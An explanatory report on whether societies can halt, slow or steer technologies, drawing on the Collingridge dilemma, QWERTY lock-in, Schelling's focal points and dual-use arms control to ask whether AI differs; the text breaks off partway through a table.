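# Halting and steering transformative technologies: the historical record and whether AI is different

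## What does it mean to halt, slow or steer a technology?

Governments, companies, professions and ordinary buyers have long tried to decide which technologies their societies use, how soon, and for what purposes. Their tools include bans, licences, taxes, treaties, technical standards, research budgets and refusal to buy. Many writers on the subject think these efforts mostly fail once a technology is in wide use, and that the successful ones usually blocked the technology outright rather than redirected it. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), some people want to pause development, some want to shape it as it continues, and some think neither can work. All of them cite earlier technologies, and they disagree partly about what counts as control.

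### Three verbs and four stages

To halt a technology is to stop its development or use, in one region or worldwide, for years or longer. To slow it is to let it proceed later, or at a lower rate, than it otherwise would. To steer it is to change what it does, or who uses it for what, in an intended direction while it continues. For example, a country that closes its nuclear reactors has halted nuclear power at home. One that spends ten extra years on every licence has slowed it, and one that keeps its reactors running but opens its fuel to inspectors, so that none of it goes into weapons, has steered it. A conditional pause is a halt meant to end once developers meet stated conditions, usually of safety. In *This time is always different*, the economist Robin Hanson (2026) doubts that any committee has ever carried one through.

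Halting, slowing and steering overlap. A long enough delay is effectively a halt, and halting one use of a technology can amount to steering the technology as a whole. A school that bans phones in class, for example, stops one use of the phone and leaves the rest alone. Whether anyone controlled a technology can therefore depend on how broadly one defines it.

Attempts to control a technology can come at four stages: research, when people are finding out whether something is possible; development, when they are building a version that works; first deployment; and wide use. In the early history of the atomic bomb, each proposal for control had to persuade a more difficult audience than the one before, first a laboratory, then a president at war, then a rival power. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, retold that history in *Wired* (2000). Shortly after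 Germany's surrender in 1945, some physicists felt that the bomb project should perhaps stop, which would have been a halt during development. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work, argued for going on, and Joy suspects that momentum counted for more than Oppenheimer's reasons because the first test was close. Other scientists suggested demonstrating the bomb instead of dropping it on Japanese cities, partly to improve the chances of arms control after the war. That was an attempt to steer the first deployment. In 1946 the United Nations received the Baruch Plan, which grew out of a proposal that states hand their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. It never adopted the plan, and the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949.

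The Collingridge dilemma makes it hard to decide when to intervene in a technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change but its effects are unknown, and by the time people learn them, it is hard to change.

Unlike a bomb, which is a narrow technology, AI may be a general-purpose technology, one that people use across most of the economy and that keeps improving. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, give the steam engine, electricity and the computer as examples. The IMF (2025) suggests that AI may rival these three, but warns that its full economic effect will take time. Ben Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues from history that such technologies transform economies, armies and politics, but very gradually and in a staggered fashion. He allows that AI could bring unusually profound change if it came to replace human labour in most fields. Gradual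 spread leaves more time for someone to act, but halting a general-purpose technology means halting a great many uses at once, most of which nobody objects to.

Classifying AI in this way means choosing a reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how a new case is likely to go. Treaties are among the precedents for someone who groups AI with biological weapons, but not for someone who groups it with electricity.

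Leverage is the ability to make a lasting difference to an outcome in a direction foreseen to be good. In an earlier talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), Garfinkel used the idea to argue that even if a technology will change the world, working on it may not be a good way to improve the future. The wheel, steel and electricity changed a great deal, but he finds it very hard to imagine what an individual near their beginnings could have done that was both lasting and foreseeably good. Leverage requires an outcome that could go one way or the other and would then last, and the size of a technology's impact guarantees neither.

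### Three claims that travel together

People who argue that AI is beyond control, or that it is not, tend to run together three separate claims:

- Deployed technologies resist control. Once a technology is in wide use, societies can rarely stop it or redirect it.
- Steering is harder than halting. Societies manage to block technologies more often than they manage to change a technology's course.
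- AI breaks the pattern. It will be much harder to control than its predecessors were, or much easier.

Any one of these claims could be true while the other two are false. If it is true only that deployed technologies resist control, then bans on established technologies fail at least as often as attempts to redirect them, and AI, once it has spread, will be as hard to control as the car. If it is true only that steering is harder than halting, then societies control established technologies fairly often, AI included, and prohibition is the tool that usually works. Finally, earlier technologies might have yielded readily to both bans and redirection, and AI might still escape both. Joy gives one reason why a new technology could do so. Uranium has to be mined and refined, whereas anyone can copy an idea freely.

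These claims need to be kept separate because evidence for one may not support another. If a government abandons a weapon before fielding it, that shows states can halt a technology during development. It is no evidence about technologies already in wide use, and little evidence about steering. Arguments about whether a pause is desirable also need to be kept separate from arguments about whether it is feasible. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology among many, but a pause would have threatened progress in most of the others. If the comparison is right, it is a reason not to want a pause, but it doesn't show whether anyone could enforce one.

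### Von Neumann, Joy and Hanson

The pessimistic view is older than the present dispute. The mathematician John von Neumann (1955) set it out in *Can we survive technology?*, an article in *Fortune* magazine. One of his computers had helped to build the hydrogen bomb, and President Eisenhower had since appointed him to the US Atomic Energy Commission. He argued that the industrial revolution had relieved its tensions for a century and a half by spreading over more territory, but that its effects now reached across the whole earth and it had no room left to spread. He gave several reasons why the obvious remedy, forbidding the most dangerous technologies, would fail.

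One reason is that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. He pointed to military secrecy, which is meant to keep one body of knowledge apart from another and succeeds for perhaps half a decade. He also argued that when a forbidden technique is close to a profitable one and has military value, whoever breaks the ban gains a great deal, so the ban has to hold worldwide. But an authority strong enough to enforce it everywhere could exist only if nations had already settled their quarrels. His last and, in his view, most important reason was that prohibition ran against the spirit of the industrial age. People would accept it only after the disasters they feared had already happened, and even the recent world wars had not disillusioned them enough. "For progress there is no cure," he concluded. What remained was to make a long series of small, correct decisions from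 day to day.

Von Neumann's argument supports present-day pessimists less than it seems to, because he was arguing against halting technology. He believed that continual adjustment could bring some safety, though it would be relative and never finished, and such adjustment is closer to steering. His position is almost the opposite of the view that societies can block technologies but cannot redirect them. He also conceded that gaining a few years may be worthwhile in the military case, which is a case for slowing.

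The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, thinks that von Neumann intended a general argument, not one limited to his main examples of nuclear weapons and climate control. If so, the argument depends heavily on the premise that the useful and the harmful cannot be separated, which is surely truer of some technologies than of others. Von Neumann's forecasts are another reason for caution. He thought that energy might be free within a few decades, and that people would probably be intervening in the climate on a vast scale. Neither has happened. He did warn that most first guesses about the effects of new technology are wrong, but that warning also weakens his own remedy, because whoever makes the small, correct decisions needs some idea of where the technology is going.

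Joy took the opposite side on halting. His *Wired* essay concerned genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, whose products he feared might copy themselves. He rejected escape into space because it would leave most people behind and might bring the dangers along, and defensive shields because they would be about as dangerous as the things they defended against. The remaining option was what he called relinquishment, which meant "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He wrote that society was entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes", although he thought it could still change course.

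As a precedent, Joy offered the United States' decision to give up developing biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions. The decision was self-interested. Such weapons take enormous effort to create, but others could then copy them easily, so pursuing them would have made the country less safe. International conventions on biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy also saw a limit to the precedent, which is that a ban is harder to verify when forbidden work is harder to tell from legitimate work. He thought the nuclear technologies of 1945 had been reasonably easy to divide into military and commercial (he and von Neumann flatly disagree on this), while the new technologies were thoroughly commercial. He expected their commercial character to cause the most trouble, and biological weapons had not posed that problem.

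*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply to Joy published within weeks, dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic. Joy's own emphasis also seems to have shifted. Danaylov (2010), in *Bill Joy At TED*, presents a later talk by Joy under the heading that we cannot pick the future but can steer it.

Hanson gave a different reason for the same pessimism. While touring with a book about a future that most of his listeners disliked, he kept hearing that it could not happen because most people would not want it. In *No One Rules The World* he replied that this treats social outcomes as a weighted average of what individuals want. He argued that coordination is hard, and that when people act locally for local ends, the combined result can be something most of them dislike. He wrote that mostly no one has steered technology, and that new technology has mostly appeared whenever someone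 somewhere wanted it enough, whatever the rest of the world thought.

Von Neumann's obstacle lies partly in the technology, because useful and harmful techniques are hard to separate. Hanson's lies entirely in people, so they should be able to overcome it wherever they manage to organise. His post is short and relies heavily on the word "mostly" without offering any cases. Nor does his argument imply that nobody can halt a technology. In his 2026 post, Hanson grants that opponents have often blocked big changes, at least in some large region for a time. Together, the two posts come close to the claim that halting is easier than steering.

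### Does technology drive society?

These arguments reflect an older debate. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to the result. The opposing view, often called social shaping or social construction, holds that people's choices, interests and institutions decide which designs succeed and what they are for. Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) describe the strict form of determinism as treating technology as an autonomous agent with causal effects of its own, and the strict form of the opposing view as holding that social processes shape both innovation and use. The slides also note a standard criticism of strict determinism, that it fails to explain how change comes about.

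Competition between states may be the missing mechanism. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid attack or coercion by others, and that leaders do more to speed adoption when competition among states is stronger. Each government still chooses, but if declining a technology leaves a country exposed, most will adopt it, and the technology will seem to advance by itself. On this reading, determinism can be right about technologies over which rivals compete hard, and social shaping about those a society can refuse without much penalty.

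Whether people believe a technology can be halted or steered also matters. Taylor Dotson (2015) examines how people come to see certain technologies as obligatory or unavoidable, and treats that belief as a barrier to democratic control. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024), the philosopher Nir Eisikovits calls talk of AI's inevitability the latest version of determinism, and points out that companies selling AI benefit when customers believe AI is inevitable. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false, since a seller can profit from saying something true. His stronger evidence is the smartphone, which people regarded as a fact of life for some fifteen years. Then data on harm to teenagers' mental health began to emerge, and school districts across the United States started to ban phones.

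### What counts as success

From here on, this report judges attempts to halt, slow or steer a technology only by whether they work. A halt can succeed completely and still be a mistake. Hanson, for example, thinks that regions that blocked big changes have, on average, ended up worse off for it.

The measures of a halt are its reach and duration. Reach is whether the halt held in one country, in a bloc or everywhere, and whether it covered the whole technology or a single use. Duration is how many years passed before development or use resumed, if it ever did. A ten-year regional halt is a real halt, but it is poor evidence that the world could stop the same technology for fifty years.

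A change in a technology counts as steering if it was intended, it lasted, and it would not have happened anyway. These three tests are adapted from Garfinkel's account of leverage, but they do not require the change to be good. A technology that happens to develop in a convenient direction fails the first test, and a tax that moves buyers to smaller cars only until the next government repeals it fails the second. The third is the hardest to apply because it requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. A rule requiring cleaner engines, for example, achieves little if engineers were about to build them for reasons of cost.

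The school phone bans do fairly well on these terms. The districts meant to change how pupils used their phones, and pupils were very unlikely to put them away unprompted. It is not yet known whether the bans will last, and they apply only at school.

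## Why does a technology become harder to control once it is in use?

The Collingridge dilemma helps explain why school districts were so slow to ban phones. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people have to know about or foresee them and be able to change the technology. The information problem, a lack of knowledge about the harms, comes early in a technology's life, and the power problem, the difficulty of making changes, comes later.

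Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Those harms are now easy to list, but the car is hard to change. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". This implies that late control can still succeed, although he also thought that control was "not rarely impossible".

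More research in 1908 would not have solved the information problem, because much of the information did not exist yet. The law professor Edward Parson points out in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that a technology's effects depend on which products people build with it, how widely those products spread and how people change their behaviour in response. A society therefore learns about the effects largely by letting the technology spread, but that spread also makes the technology hard to change. Governments now face the same choice over AI. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, describes it as a choice between regulating too little, which may expose citizens to risk, and too much, which may limit innovation or drive it elsewhere.

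### Sources of entrenchment

Collingridge used the term "entrenchment" for the process that separates the two problems. It has several sources, which differ in how long they last and what it would take to overcome them.

The simplest reason is sunk investment. An owner who has already paid for a plant will keep running it as long as that costs less than building and running a replacement. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, considers this the least interesting reason because it lasts only as long as the equipment does. Collingridge took it more seriously because some equipment is very large and long-lasting. He looked for long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Such projects may be cheap to run once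 built, but a society that regrets one has lost a great deal of money and time.

A technology can long outlast its original equipment when other systems have been built to work with it. More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. Puffert traces this gauge to George Stephenson, who had worked with it on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept using it. Engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge, and none of the early equipment is still running. But track and wheels have to fit each other, and railways almost never replace both at once. A line that changed its gauge alone would also cut itself off from neighbouring lines.

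Trained users have a similar effect, but the investment is in their skills. Typewriter makers chose the QWERTY layout partly to stop the keys from jamming. Computers do not jam, but Language Log's *QWERTY forever* notes that millions of people had already learned to type on QWERTY by the time computers arrived.

The people who benefit from a technology also make it harder to control. Parson observes that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and fall on everyone. The beneficiaries therefore have more reason to organise than the victims do, and by the time the harms are clear, the beneficiaries have a business to defend. Collingridge thought that experts made this worse, because those who know most about an entrenched technology often work for the organisations that promote it. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge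 and the dilemma of control*, mention the scientist Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings determined a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.

Planners can also entrench a technology while trying to be careful. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in which an electricity planner, afraid of shortages, assumes that demand will grow and builds enough large power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more electricity because it is plentiful, and the forecast comes true. The planner never finds out whether saving energy or building smaller plants would have been better.

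The historian Thomas Hughes called the combined effect technological momentum. In his account, society can shape a young technical system fairly easily. As the system grows, it gathers equipment, organisations, skills and people whose careers depend on it, and it comes to shape society more than society shapes it. Hughes meant this as a middle position between technological determinism and social construction, and he did not think momentum was irresistible. If he was right, social construction describes a system's early period and determinism describes its later one. But the concept includes no way to measure momentum, so we can't use it to predict which mature systems would yield to pressure.

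### Returns that rise with adoption

Some technologies become more valuable to each user as more people use them. A telephone is more useful when there are more people to call, and the makers of a machine that sells well gain more experience they can use to improve it. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. The economist Brian Arthur modelled what happens when two such technologies compete in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

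Suppose design A is worth 10 to a user, design B is worth 15, and each existing user of a design adds 1 to its value for the next person who adopts it. If neither design has any users, a newcomer picks B. But if A has six users and B has none, A is worth 16 and B is worth 15, so the newcomer picks A even though B is the better design. A then has seven users, which gives everyone who comes later even more reason to pick it.

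*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a guide to the mathematics, gives the general rule. A newcomer who prefers B picks A when nA − nB > (b − a)/s, where a and b are the basic values of the two designs to that user, s is the value that each existing user adds, and nA and nB are the numbers of users. In the example, (15 − 10)/1 is 5, so A wins once it leads by more than five users.

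If everyone had faced these values from the start, A would never have won its first user. Arthur suggested in an early version of the model, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), that a lead like this usually arises because people adopt a technology that suits the conditions of the time, and by the time those conditions change, users and their other equipment have adapted to it. Chance can also produce a lead. In the main version of the model, half of the newcomers prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. At first everyone picks their favourite, and the lead wanders like the running score in a series of coin tosses. Eventually a run of one type pushes the lead past the threshold, and from then on everyone picks the same design.

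The example also shows why the power problem gets worse with time. When A leads by six users to none, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 wins the next buyer for B. When A has a hundred users, the next buyer values A at 110 and B at 15, so the subsidy has to exceed 95. Arthur assumed that people choose once and never switch. If they could switch, and a design's value depended on how many others were currently using it, the hundred users of A would each gain 5 by moving to B together, but anyone who moved alone would drop from 109 to 15.

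Arthur concluded that where returns rise with adoption, a small government subsidy will not revive the losing technology, while a large one will swing the whole market and drive out the winner. A government that wanted to keep both road and rail freight healthy, for example, would have trouble finding a subsidy in between. If Arthur is right, moderate measures to steer a locked-in technology will often achieve nothing, and drastic ones will replace the technology instead of steering it.

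The model can also produce lock-in when the better design looks worse at first. Puffert reproduces a case in which A is worth 10 to the first adopter and 19 after ninety others have adopted it, while B is worth 4 at first but would be worth 31 after ninety. Each newcomer sensibly chooses A, so nobody finds out that B would have become more valuable.

Not every technology becomes harder to displace as it spreads. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive because engineers use up the best dam sites, and Arthur expected most ways of generating electricity to end up sharing the market for similar reasons. Two technologies can also share a market if the gains from adoption eventually level off. In the model, a technology becomes steadily harder to displace if its value to users keeps rising with adoption, so applying the model to a particular technology requires evidence that its value does keep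 rising.

### Did the wrong keyboard win?

The best-known evidence for lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David introduced to economics in 1985. In his account, summarised by Puffert, typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing first on QWERTY machines. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and learners chose the keyboard that offices had bought. By the time August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, QWERTY was too well established to displace, although experiments appeared to show that Dvorak's was better. His keyboard did not catch on even though the US Navy tested it during the Second World War and reported that production rose by about 74 per cent after some training, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

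Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) describes their search for a Navy study of the Dvorak keyboard. Many scholars had mentioned the study, but the two economists could not find it in any of the libraries they tried, and they eventually got a copy from a group of Dvorak enthusiasts. The Navy had retrained fourteen typists on Dvorak keyboards, and after 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent. Another eighteen typists, retrained on QWERTY, had improved by 28 per cent.

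The comparison was unfair. The study measured the Dvorak group's improvement from each typist's first test to the last, but measured the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four, which raised the starting speed and lowered the final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the measured improvement on QWERTY by almost half. The study also didn't explain how the typists were chosen. Its author appears to have been Dvorak himself, who was then a naval officer and owned the patent. The US government ran a trial in 1956 and decided to stay with QWERTY, and later ergonomic studies found that Dvorak's advantage was at most two to six per cent.

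Liebowitz and Margolis have by far the better evidence on the quality of the keyboards, but they are less convincing on how QWERTY won. Puffert notes that they never dealt with David's point about typing schools. They argued that makers of other keyboards could have offered lessons with their machines, but gave no evidence that any did so in the years that mattered. Economists were still arguing about QWERTY when *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) opened with a remark by Margolis about how to test the layout in French and German.

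Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the market chose a perfectly good keyboard, and more broadly that people with some foresight will usually avoid bad outcomes because there is money in doing so. For example, the owner of a superior design can sell it below cost until enough people use it, and recover the loss later. They divided path dependence, the influence of past choices on present outcomes, into three degrees. In the first, the outcome is as good as any other. In the second, the outcome is worse than it might have been, but only because nobody could have known better at the time or because changing would cost more than it is worth. In the third, people could have avoided or corrected a bad outcome at a reasonable cost but didn't. They considered only the third a market failure, and thought that nobody had ever demonstrated an example of it.

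Collingridge's dilemma doesn't require third-degree path dependence. The car is a fair example of the second degree, because nobody could have known better in 1908 and changing it today is expensive. The remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis had in mind also depends on someone being able to profit from the better outcome. A manufacturer can make money from a faster keyboard, if there is one, but it is much harder to make money from clean air, because the people who would benefit mostly aren't the customers. Even if markets always gave buyers the best product available, governments could still face an entrenched technology that harms everyone else. The claim that technologies persist and are expensive to change therefore survives, but the lock-in argument loses its most famous evidence that the wrong technology wins.

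Liebowitz and Margolis also provide some evidence that lock-in has limits. In Reason they list technologies that lost their hold on the market, including mainframe computers, typewriters and the operating system DOS. They point out that DOS users who moved to Windows could keep their hardware, while moving to a Macintosh meant throwing much of it away. An entrenched technology seems easiest to replace when its successor works with what people already own. That offers some hope for steering, if someone can design a less harmful version of a technology that fits into the existing system.

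### How far the dilemma holds

Collingridge drew mainly on the experience of the 1960s and 1970s. Parson argues that the experience of the following four decades refutes the most extreme form of the dilemma, which holds that adequate control is impossible, though he thinks the underlying tension is real and widespread. Rich democracies have reduced many of the harms of established technologies. Parson explains this record by treating knowledge and control as conditions that vary from case to case, and strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

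| Kind of risk | Knowledge when it matters | Capacity for control | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar kind of harm | Good | Known tools, contested politics | Exhaust fumes, industrial pollutants |
| Complex system with rare disasters | Weak, but improves with experience | Strong | Nuclear power, civil aviation |
| Extreme risk from scientific research | Very weak | Very strong | Early genetic engineering, particle colliders |
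| Newly discovered kind of harm | Late and disputed | Weak, because use is already widespread | Smog, damage to the ozone layer |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Weak | Weak and scattered | Smartphones and driving safety |
| Loosely defined technology | Very weak | Weak, because the target is unclear | Nanotechnology, synthetic biology, AI |

Parson counts the first three kinds as broadly well managed and the other three as difficult. Most of the successes are of the first kind. Even when a machine is new, the chemistry of its fumes is usually familiar, so regulators know what to look for before it spreads. Parson writes that advocates of control often lose at first, but as the number of vehicles or factories grows, it becomes easier to show that the harm is serious, and meanwhile engineers show that they can reduce it at a moderate cost. This is an important correction to Collingridge,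 who emphasised how growth strengthens a technology's defenders, because it shows that growth can strengthen its opponents too. But as Parson acknowledges, polluting first and cleaning up afterwards works only if the damage is reversible.

Parson's other examples of success are less convincing. He calls nuclear power well managed, except for its waste and the diversion of material to weapons, because it has killed far fewer people than many expected. He attributes this to layers of backup equipment, a small number of sites and general agreement that safety rules should be strict. But Collingridge also objected that nuclear power is a huge commitment that is hard to reverse, and a low death toll does not make it easier to reverse. Parson admits that the absence of a catastrophe from scientific research could be due to good management or luck.

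Croy objects to Collingridge's description of the problem as a dilemma. A dilemma has only two possibilities, and Croy argues that most technologies are at neither extreme. People usually know something about the effects before it is too late to act. In 1990, for example, they could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the petrol car. Collingridge gave no test for when a technology counts as new, so it is hard to tell how many cases his argument covers.

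Other critics, whom Genus and Stirling review, think Collingridge separated technology too sharply from society. They find the division into an early and a late stage too simple, and say that much of the useful work happens in between, while engineers, users and officials are still settling what a technology is for. Like Croy's objection, this weakens the dilemma by suggesting a period in which people know a fair amount and can still act. None of these critics shows that the period is long, or that anyone can recognise it at the time.

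### Choosing technologies whose mistakes are cheap to undo

Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars constantly cite his dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his work, which is largely about how to respond to it. He wanted to reduce the power problem in advance by choosing technologies that remain easy to correct. He thought trying to solve the information problem through better forecasting was futile, because nobody can foresee how a new technology will turn out.

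Collingridge called a decision corrigible if its mistakes do little damage and people can find and fix them quickly and cheaply. In practice, this favours many small units over a few large ones, low fixed costs over high ones, and keeping several options open so that a society never depends on just one. By this reasoning, a country unsure how much electricity it will need would do better with many small generators that it can add or retire one at a time than with a few giant plants, even if the giant plants produced cheaper power. He accepted that flexibility usually costs more. He also wanted public scrutiny of a technology to continue for as long as it was in use, and the people it affected to have a real say.

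Croy's main objection is that if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated what it would cost to monitor or correct it, and so nobody could have said how much flexibility was worth paying for. Collingridge answered that one can judge flexibility from the technology itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world. He is partly right, because construction time and capital cost are known from the start, so it is often possible to tell which of two designs would be cheaper to abandon. But that doesn't show how much more a society should pay for the one that is cheaper to abandon, and Croy is right that the answer depends on how likely and how serious the mistakes are. He proposes, more modestly, that at least some of the versions of a technology under development should be easy to correct.

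The remedy also needs someone able to choose. Collingridge recognised that competition between firms or states narrows the options, because rivals concentrate on improving the technology they all expect to win and stop exploring alternatives. But Genus and Stirling point out that he said little about who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over more powerful interests. They also see a conflict between his preference for small steps and problems such as climate change, which may need large, rapid ones.

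The keyboard suggests a further gap in the remedy. Typewriters are small and fairly cheap, and an office can buy them one at a time, so by most of Collingridge's measures they were about as flexible as a technology can be. Yet their keyboard layout has lasted for some 150 years. His measures are good at detecting sunk investment and dependence on heavy infrastructure, but much worse at detecting habits and returns that rise with adoption, which can both entrench a product even when it is cheap to replace.

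## Why might stopping a technology be easier than steering it?

Entrenchment makes an established technology hard to change and hard to get rid of. An office that won't retrain its typists on a new keyboard is even less likely to give up typing. If societies do find it easier to halt technologies than to steer them, something other than entrenchment must explain it. Most of the possible explanations concern the people trying to control the technology: what they know, what they fear, how many of them have to agree, and whether they can check on each other.

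### Ignorance and blame

A city that worries about injuries from electric scooters can ban them without knowing anything about brakes, speed limiters or how riders would respond to a helmet rule. To make them safer instead, it has to know something about all three. Steering a technology requires some idea of where it is heading, where it should go and what would move it there, while stopping it requires only the judgement that people would be better off without it. Collingridge's information problem is therefore worse for those who want to steer. But the judgement that a technology should be stopped can easily be wrong. Early on, its benefits are as hard to foresee as its harms, and a ban may lead people to switch to something more dangerous, as when scooter riders buy motorcycles.

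Officials who are unsure also have a personal reason to refuse. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws on case studies by its researcher Jeffrey Heninger, notes that regulators take the blame if they approve something that goes badly, but get little credit if it goes well, and nobody holds them to account for refusing something good. Suppose a regulator thinks a drug has a 90 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 10 per cent chance of killing 100 people. Approval would save a net 890 lives on average. But if the public gives a hundredth as much credit for a life saved as it gives blame for a death, the regulator can expect 9 units of credit and 10 of blame, and so does better by refusing.

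One of the case studies concerns human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. Nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several through the usual process. The people an earlier vaccine would have saved could not know that, so they could not complain.

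It is less clear how much anyone wanted to run these trials. Pfizer and Moderna might have gained little from selling the same vaccines two months earlier, and AI Impacts treats such doubts as the main reason to question whether its cases show strong resistance to temptation. Fear of blame also explains delay at least as well as halts. An official who orders a design change will share the blame if the new design fails, which is a reason to refuse permission instead. But asking for another study is just as safe for the official.

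### One veto can be enough

A technology that needs several permissions can fail at any of them. *Symmetric Tragedies* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2000) illustrates this with a vacant lot beside a village. If anyone may park there, too many people do, and the crowding destroys the lot's advantage. This is the tragedy of the commons. If drivers need permits from two different people, too few park, because each issuer sets a price without considering the customers it drives away from the other. Economists call this an anticommons.

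In the model, the price that drivers will pay falls in a straight line as the lot fills, according to P = a − bQ, where Q is the number of cars and a and b are constants. If parking is free, a/b cars turn up. With n permit issuers, the number settles at (a/b)/(n + 1). If 100 cars would park for free, a single owner admits 50, two issuers admit 33, and nine issuers admit 10. If instead nine people can each bring in cars but cannot keep anyone else's out, they bring in 90. In both cases with nine people, the lot earns 36 per cent of what a single owner would make.

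The issuers in this model all want to sell permits, and the lot still goes to waste. An issuer who disliked cars could keep it empty by refusing to issue any. *The Jurisdictional Anticommons* applies the idea to pipelines and power lines, which any jurisdiction along the route may be able to veto, so one county's refusal can stop a power line that the others have approved.

Vetoes can also be used to steer, though. A county that can block a power line can threaten to do so unless the company buries it. Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge that the permit issuers could strike a deal that left them all better off, but assume that something prevents it. That assumption becomes more realistic as the number of parties grows.

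### "No gas" and "some gas"

Halting has another advantage when rivals must settle on a limit but cannot talk freely. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) studied such situations in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He asked pairs of people to divide $100 without communicating. Neither would get anything if their claims added up to more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. In another game, two commanders each had to choose a line for their troops to hold, and would end up fighting unless the lines matched. Most players drew their line along the river on the map. The other fifteen drew fourteen different lines.

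Options like the river are called focal points. People converge on them because they stand out and because each person expects the other to notice them too. Schelling used the idea to explain why the two sides in the Second World War did not use poison gas. They could have allowed it only against soldiers, only for the defending side, or only after a warning, and some of these limits might have been fairer. But allowing some gas would have meant agreeing on how much, where and in what circumstances, which enemies who are barely communicating cannot do. Using none avoided these questions. Similarly, the line between atomic and other weapons held in Korea, and Schelling thought a limit on the size of atomic weapons would have been much harder to keep.

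The argument also applies to open bargaining, though less strongly. In Schelling's example, a negotiator who has been demanding 60 per cent can retreat to 50 and hold firm there, but one who retreats to 49 looks likely to keep conceding. A company that agrees to sell none of a product has a similarly obvious place to stop, whereas one that agrees to sell only a little may have to argue about the amount every year.

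Even a clear line needs something to enforce it. Schelling wrote, in a later passage reprinted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, that any understanding about gas was voluntary and reciprocal, and that only the threat of reciprocal use could enforce it. Rival companies mostly lack such a threat, because a firm can hardly punish a competitor for selling a product by selling it too.

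A clear rule also doesn't have to cover the whole technology. "No phones in class" is about as clear as "no phones", and it steers how phones are used instead of halting their use. Schelling's argument therefore favours flat prohibitions, including narrow ones, over limits of degree.

### A blocked technology stops getting cheaper

Most products become cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Cost tends to fall by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Suppose the first unit costs 100 and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent. After ten doublings, or about a thousand units, a unit costs about 11. If a government bans the product after two doublings, the cost stays at 64 while rival products continue to improve. Even if the ban is later lifted, buyers may no longer want it. AI Impacts believes this has happened to nuclear power since about 1970.

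In Arthur's model of increasing returns, a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. A halt makes this process work against the technology. If the halt lasts a few years, it becomes easier to maintain, because fewer engineers and investors remain to campaign against it and they have less to offer. A technology that is being steered keeps getting cheaper and gaining users, and its makers may develop it in ways the original rule did not anticipate, so whoever is steering it has to keep revising the rule.

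The effect depends on how much of the world's experience making the product the ban cuts off. If one country prohibits a product and ten others keep making it, the price continues to fall and the ban becomes harder to maintain. Progress in other industries can also undo the effect, because a banned device made mostly of computer chips gets cheaper whenever chips do.

### Telling permitted uses from forbidden ones

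A limit also needs someone to notice when a party breaks it, which is difficult when a technology has both civilian and military uses. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe argue that the difficulty depends on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses (distinguishability) and how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology (integration). When distinguishability is low, states need more intrusive inspections to catch cheating. But states refuse these inspections when integration is high, because they expose other military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone", where they expect arms control to fail.

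They tested this on 24 weapons technologies. Some of these changed over time, so there are 29 episodes in all.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Main obstacle | Episodes with an agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | Few | 2 of 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970 |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | Detecting violations | 3 of 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology |
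| Easy to tell apart | High | Exposing other secrets | 16 of 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
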